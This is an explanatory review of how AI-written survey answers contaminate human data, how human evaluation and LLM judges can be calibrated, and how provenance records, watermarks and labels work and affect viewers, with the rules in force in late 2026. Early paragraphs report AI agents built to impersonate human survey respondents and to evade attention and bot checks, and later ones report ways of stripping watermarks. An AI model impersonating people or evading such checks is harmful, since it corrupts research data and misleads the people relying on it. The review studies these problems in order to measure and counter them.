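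When a sample of human writing is contaminated with machine-generated texts, human writing looks more like machine writing than it is. If models wrote 30% of the texts that a researcher labels as human, a judge who recognised every text correctly would appear to have a false-alarm rate of 30%. Contamination also makes readers' preference for human writing look weaker. Readers who choose real human texts over a model's 70% of the time would seem to choose them only 64% of the time, if they had no preference between two machine texts.

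An AI agent can also take a whole survey by itself. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built one that gave coherent answers and passed standard attention checks and checks for AI. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing one survey is much easier than keeping up a false identity on a platform that tracks its members over time. They also complain that Westwood withheld the code. One of them works for the survey platform Prolific and another has advised it.

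In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) measured how common AI agents might be among online survey respondents. They tried 12 tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person, then kept the five that agents often failed and people rarely failed. The best one examined typing. Others used instructions in invisible text, which only software would read, or questions that reveal knowledge few people have. Every agent that ran on simple instructions failed at least one of the five tests, compared with only 2.4% of the in-person group.

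Respondents' failure rates on seven online platforms ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Mechanical Turk. If every agent fails and 2.4% of people fail by mistake, those rates imply that about 4% and 40% of respondents were agents. With a sample of 200, Prolific's failure rate is too close to the in-person rate to show that any agents were present. On the other platforms, some of the respondents who failed may have been people who pasted in answers.

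A study funded by Prolific found lower rates. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the study's software flagged under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. The flagged answers were poor, which suggests older scripted bots rather than chatbots. Westwood notes Prolific's financial interest and says outsiders can't check the software. Still, both studies found that rates differ greatly between platforms.

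Neither result contradicts the higher estimates for summarising. A test for agents can miss a person who takes the survey but asks a chatbot to write one answer, and it can miss a well-designed agent. An expert who knew Zhang and colleagues' tests built an agent that the tests never caught, although it took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1. Cheaper and faster models would weaken the protection that this time and expense provide. Many detection experiments recruited participants from the same platforms, so future ones will need to check that their participants are people.

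### Better ways to use human judgement

Evaluators do best when they can check an answer instead of relying on their impression of it. Developers can help by dividing a long answer into separate claims, each with its source, and by running tests that the model has not learned to pass.

Evaluators can estimate how many errors they miss by planting known ones. If reviewers catch 60% of the planted errors and also find 12 real ones, there were probably about 20 real errors, so about eight remain. This assumes that the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones, which may be far too optimistic, because Wen and colleagues' models made more persuasive mistakes after training. The planted errors should therefore be mistakes that the current model made and that experts identified without a time limit. There should also be many of them, because a reviewer who catches 40 out of 50 could have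 a true detection rate anywhere from about 67% to 89%. Including correct answers as well makes it possible to measure false alarms, so that a reviewer can't score well by rejecting everything.

Evaluators should give their confidence as a percentage, and their employers should score it in a way that rewards honesty. Wen and colleagues' scheme for programs did not. It paid $9 for a correct verdict at 100% confidence and $1 for a wrong one, compared with $4 and $2 at 75% confidence. An evaluator with a 60% chance of being right would earn $5.80 on average by claiming certainty and $3.20 by claiming 75%. The researchers wanted to discourage people from answering "50%", and they warn against reading the ratings as true probabilities. The Brier score avoids the problem. It is the average of

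(stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong, and lower scores are better. Someone with a 70% chance of being right can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 70% and 0.30 by saying 100%.

Many teams now use a language model as the judge, and justify it by showing that it agrees with people. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), OpenAI's o3 agreed with the average of several crowd workers better than the typical worker did (0.58 compared with 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement). But agreement isn't accuracy, since a model can learn people's mistakes along with their good judgements. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes keeping human reviews for a sample and using them to correct the model's. In the simplest case, with a random sample, the estimate is

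model's average over all answers + average of (human score − model's score) in the sample

Suppose a model passes 90% of 10,000 answers, but in a random sample of 400 it passes 88% and human reviewers pass 80%. Subtracting that 8-point gap from 90% gives a corrected estimate of 82%. Kim suggests more human reviews for the kinds of answer on which the model predicts people's ratings badly. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) warns against checking mainly the answers a model is unsure about, because that leaves out its confident mistakes, unless the final calculation allows for how the sample was chosen. Neither method can correct the human reviewers' own errors, so the reviewers need testing with planted errors first.

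Finally, anyone who compares AI systems with people needs some participants who are known to be human. Zhang and colleagues' in-person group cost more than an online sample, but without it they would have misread the results of several tests. More than 16% of the in-person participants failed some of these tests, and online those failures would have looked like the work of bots.

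## What does this mean for labels, watermarks and provenance records?

AI-generated pictures and recordings need marking largely because people can't reliably recognise them. Participants in Cooke and colleagues' survey caught only 39% of the synthetic items. Software reads a technical mark, so the mark works equally well however realistic the content is. Automatic detectors also spare people from having to judge for themselves, but they estimate the origin from the content itself, and a new generator can defeat them.

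Any marking scheme still depends on people. Someone has to attach the mark, and whoever passes the file on has to leave the mark in place. The viewer then has to notice it, understand that it shows where the content came from and not whether it is true, and decide whether to trust whoever attached it.

### Signed provenance records

The best-known standard for provenance records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Making and checking a record takes four steps:

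1. A camera, editing program or generator lists facts about the file, such as which tool made it, when, and whether AI was involved.
2. The same tool computes a short code, called a hash, from the file's contents and adds it to the record. Any change to the protected contents would change the hash.
3. The tool signs the record with a secret cryptographic key and attaches a certificate that identifies the signer.
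4. The viewer's software recomputes the hash and checks the signature and certificate.

A successful check shows who signed the record and that the protected parts of the file have not changed since. It doesn't show that the content is true, as *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) points out. For example, a photograph of a staged scene can have a valid record. Young, Vaughan and their colleagues work at Microsoft, which co-founded the coalition.

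Screenshots, re-encoding and most ways of uploading a file remove its provenance record, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). A file without a record may have come from a generator that never attached one, or from a camera and had its record removed by a website.

Valid-looking records can also mislead. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) found that approved checking tools sometimes disagreed about the same image. A tester got a camera to sign an AI-generated picture, and one tool still accepted the signature months after the manufacturer revoked the certificate. Records can also expire. An image from an Arizona government pilot passed the check in January 2025 but failed it a year later, although the file had not changed. The researchers consider the standard promising but advise against relying on it yet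 for journalism or legal evidence.

### Watermarks

A watermark is part of the content, so it can survive a screenshot that removes an attached record. Google's SynthID is a family of watermarks for pictures, sound, video and text. In a picture, it changes the pixels in a pattern too faint for people to see, but a matching detector can find it.

SynthID watermarks text by changing how a language model chooses words. The model usually has several suitable next words, and a secret key makes it slightly more likely to choose some of them. Someone with the key can then check whether a text contains more of these favoured words than you would expect by chance.

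In a simplified watermark, suppose the key favours half the possible words at each point and the model picks a favoured one 60% of the time. A 200-word watermarked text would contain about 120 favoured words, compared with about 100 in a human text, and only about 0.3% of human texts would reach 120 by chance. A 50-word watermarked text would contain about 30, compared with about 25 in a human text, and about 10% of human texts would reach 30 by chance. SynthID's scoring is more complex, but Young and colleagues report that text watermarks in general work less well on short texts and that paraphrasing can defeat them.

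A watermark is good evidence that a particular company's tool made or altered the content, but it isn't proof, because someone could add one to a genuine photograph to discredit it. Watermarks in pictures and sound can survive ordinary copying, but Young and colleagues cite methods that remove even the best ones with little loss of quality.

Viewers can't see the watermark, so they have to suspect the picture first and then find the right detector. If one company's detector finds nothing, the picture may still have come from another company's generator. Companies also have a reason to restrict access to their detectors, since an attacker could use one to test whether an edit had removed the mark.

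Young and colleagues recommend combining watermarks with signed provenance records. The watermark carries an identification number, and the company keeps a copy of the signed record under that number. If a website removes the record from the file, software can read the number from the watermark and retrieve the copy.

### Do viewers notice visible labels?

A visible label, such as "AI-generated" printed on or beside a picture, needs no special software, but it is the weakest evidence of the three because anyone can add one or crop it out. Most social media platforms rely largely on users to disclose the AI content they post (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025, *That's another doom I haven't thought about*). People who want to deceive others have no reason to disclose it.

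Even a correct label under a picture may have little effect. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (Adena, Alabrese and colleagues, 2025), 2,870 British adults read the same news article with either an agency photograph or a closely matched AI image. Some saw a caption giving the picture's source. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether the image was AI-generated.

| Picture | Answered "AI" without a caption | Answered "AI" with a caption |
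|---|---|---|
| Real photograph | 47.2% | 42.9% |
| AI-generated image | 45.8% | 51.6% |

The captions stated the correct answer, yet they raised d' only from about zero (chance) to 0.2. If readers who missed or forgot the AI label answered like those who never had one, only about 11% of readers noticed and remembered it. Readers spent more than 90 seconds on the page on average, so they weren't simply rushing. But the experiment used only one pair of pictures. It also tested memory, so more readers may have seen the label and then forgotten it.

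Neither the AI image nor the label changed how many readers asked for the publisher's newsletter. Readers who thought the picture was AI-generated were less likely to ask for the newsletter, even when the picture was real. Adena and colleagues conclude that this belief lowered demand, but readers who already distrusted the publisher may also have been more likely to think its picture was AI-generated.

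### Do labels change belief or sharing?

Labels slightly reduce belief in misleading AI images. In two experiments for *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025), Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with such images. In the first, an "AI-generated" label lowered belief in the post's claims by 0.14 standard deviations, and a "Manipulated" label lowered it by 0.27. With an effect of 0.14, a random person who saw the label would believe the claim less than a random person who didn't about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect.

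Labels overall also made people slightly less willing to share the posts, but the plain "AI-generated" label had little effect on that. Adding detail to labels may not help. In *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025), 105 participants found detailed labels more transparent but engaged with the images just as much.

All of Wittenberg and colleagues' posts were misleading, so their results can't show how labels affect true ones. Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested both kinds with 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union. Participants rejected 84.9% of false claims with labelled AI images, compared with 82.1% when the images had no label. But labels also made them doubt true claims that came with AI images, and participants who saw labels on AI images were more likely to believe false claims that came with human-made photographs.

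Overall, labels made participants slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones (d' for truth was 0.41 with labels and 0.47 without). Participants seem to have taken a label as a sign that a claim was false and the lack of one as a sign that it was true. The researchers found too few real examples of AI images with true captions, so they wrote those captions themselves. The harm to true claims may therefore be rare in practice for now. In two larger experiments, with 11,044 participants in total, labels also lowered belief in true posts and willingness to share them (*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*).

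People can also accept that something is AI-made and still be influenced by it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-generated message about a public policy. The message was equally persuasive whether it was attributed to an AI, attributed to a human expert or left unlabeled. Being persuaded despite an AI label is reasonable if the argument is sound, but people can also be influenced by evidence they have been told is fabricated. In three experiments reported in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026), 673 people watched a fake video of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. The video influenced viewers even after an explicit warning that it was a deepfake.

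### When only some items have labels

Labelling some AI images can make the unlabelled ones seem more authentic. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts and asked whether each event had really happened. Half the posts had AI images, and two groups saw labels on three of those six. The labels lowered ratings of the images they were on by about 0.27 standard deviations, or nine points on a 100-point scale, and raised ratings of unlabelled images by 0.057 standard deviations, or about two points. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports a similar effect.

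Much of this gain may have been harmless, because real photographs gained 2.4 points while unlabelled AI images gained only 1.1, which was not statistically significant. But if the 1.1-point estimate is right, labels could do more harm than good on a platform that misses most AI images. If one AI image in ten were labelled, 1.1-point gains for the other nine would roughly cancel out the nine-point drop for the labelled one. The gain would probably be smaller if people rarely saw a label, so this calculation only illustrates why coverage matters.

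Telling people that some items will lack labels may not stop them from placing extra trust in unlabelled items. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that, with warnings on disputed news, this extra trust persisted even after researchers explained the labelling policy.

### Real recordings dismissed as fake

People also mistake genuine material for AI output, and labels don't prevent this. In Höltervennhoff and colleagues' study, 67.3% of the participants who saw only correct labels thought they had noticed unlabelled AI images, although there were none. The question was somewhat leading, but Adena and colleagues found similar suspicion when nearly half their readers thought an uncredited news photograph was AI-generated. *Attractiveness shapes beliefs about whether faces are real or AI-generated* (Dolan, 2025) reports that most participants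 confidently called many faces fake, although all the faces they saw were real.

General warnings can make people more suspicious of authentic content. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* (2023), participants watched four authentic videos and one deepfake after a warning that at least one was fake. Only 21.6% identified the deepfake and no other video, while nearly half labelled more than one video fake and so misjudged at least one authentic video.

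This lets dishonest people dismiss a genuine recording by claiming that AI made it, an advantage that some researchers call the liar's dividend. Viewers can also make the accusation. In January 2021, some supporters of Donald Trump suggested that a real video in which he conceded the election was a deepfake.

The experiments show that many people are ready to doubt real material, but they don't measure how often a false denial succeeds. They probably also overstate everyday suspicion, since readers in Zhu and Molnar's study didn't suspect AI when nobody had mentioned it.

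### Marking AI content or certifying human work

A provenance record could help a photographer answer a false accusation of using AI. Young and colleagues therefore argue for "certifying reality itself" as well as marking AI content. YouTube already displays "Captured with a camera" when a video's provenance record supports that label.

Incentives favour certifying human work over marking AI content, because an honest photographer has reason to keep a certificate, while someone passing off an AI image as real has reason to remove the mark. Certification also doesn't require every company that makes a generator to cooperate. It would become more useful as AI content becomes more common, since the certificates would then identify the rarer kind of content.

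The main drawback of provenance records is that most genuine work won't have one for years. Suppose half of 1,000 photographs are AI-made and 20% of the real ones reach viewers with a valid record. The photographs without one would be 500 AI-made and 400 real, so a missing record would raise the chance that a photograph is AI-made only from 50% to 56%. A viewer who rejected every photograph without a record would reject 80% of the real ones, including those from people with old cameras and from witnesses who removed the record for their safety.

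Certification is even harder for writing. The C2PA standard covers only text in formats that can hold a provenance record, such as PDF and Office files, and a signature can't show whether the signer copied the words from a chatbot. Drafts and interviews, which both literary prizes used, are better evidence of who wrote something.

Viewers may ignore certificates as they ignore other labels. The agency credit in Adena and colleagues' experiment reduced mistaken "AI" answers by only about four percentage points. Pawelczyk and colleagues describe an encouraging result from research on news headlines, in which adding "verified" labels removed the extra trust that unlabelled headlines had gained when others carried warnings. Nobody seems to have tested whether "human-made" labels have the same effect for pictures.

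### The law in December 2026

The transparency duties in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026. Companies that provide generators must mark the output in a form that software can read, as far as technically feasible. Anyone who publishes deepfakes, or AI-generated text on matters of public interest, must label them clearly. Such text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Companies must also tell users when they are dealing with a chatbot.

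An amending regulation that came into force in July postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 but did not change the substance of these duties, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. The one extension gave generators already on the market before 2 August until 2 December to start marking their output, according to Usercentrics' *The EU AI Act Deal*. That extension has ended, but a lot of older unmarked content is still in circulation.

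The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice on 10 June 2026 to help companies comply. Jones Day expects the code to become an important reference point for showing compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice*, 2026).

California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August 2026. Legislators had delayed it from 1 January, according to Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025). It covers images, video and audio, but not text, from generators with more than a million monthly users. Their providers must embed a hidden mark, offer users a visible one, and supply a free tool that detects content from their own systems. The same amendment added later duties:

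- From January 2027, large platforms must look for standard provenance data and show users what they find. Sites that host AI models must not knowingly offer generators that leave out the required marks.
- From January 2028, makers of new cameras and recorders must let users attach provenance data.

The law requires marks that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as technically feasible. Young and colleagues object that current methods can't make such marks. They also worry that platforms may display older kinds of metadata that anyone can edit.

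China has the broadest of the three sets of rules. Since September 2025, it has required both visible labels and hidden metadata on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Pawelczyk and colleagues report that China penalises both removing a label and labelling human-made work as AI-generated. The second penalty addresses the error of mistaking human work for AI-generated content, at least when someone uses a false label to discredit a real recording.

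### What happens when there is no mark?

How much a viewer can learn from a missing mark depends on the kind of mark. A viewer can infer almost nothing from a missing C2PA record, because many ordinary actions remove it. If a company's detector finds no watermark, that company's generator becomes a less likely source, but others remain possible. A missing visible label shows only that nobody added one or someone removed it. In each case the viewer has to rely on context, an automatic detector or their own eyes.

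Overconfident viewers may not look for a mark at all, because they underestimate how often checking would correct them. Tan and colleagues' participants were 65% accurate but, by a rough conversion of their ratings, about 85% sure. They would therefore expect a perfect check to correct them about 15% of the time, when it would really do so about 35% of the time. Nobody seems to have tested whether more confident viewers check less often.

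Platforms could avoid depending on that decision by checking every file themselves and showing the result beside the file. They would need to make the result much more noticeable than the caption in Adena and colleagues' experiment.
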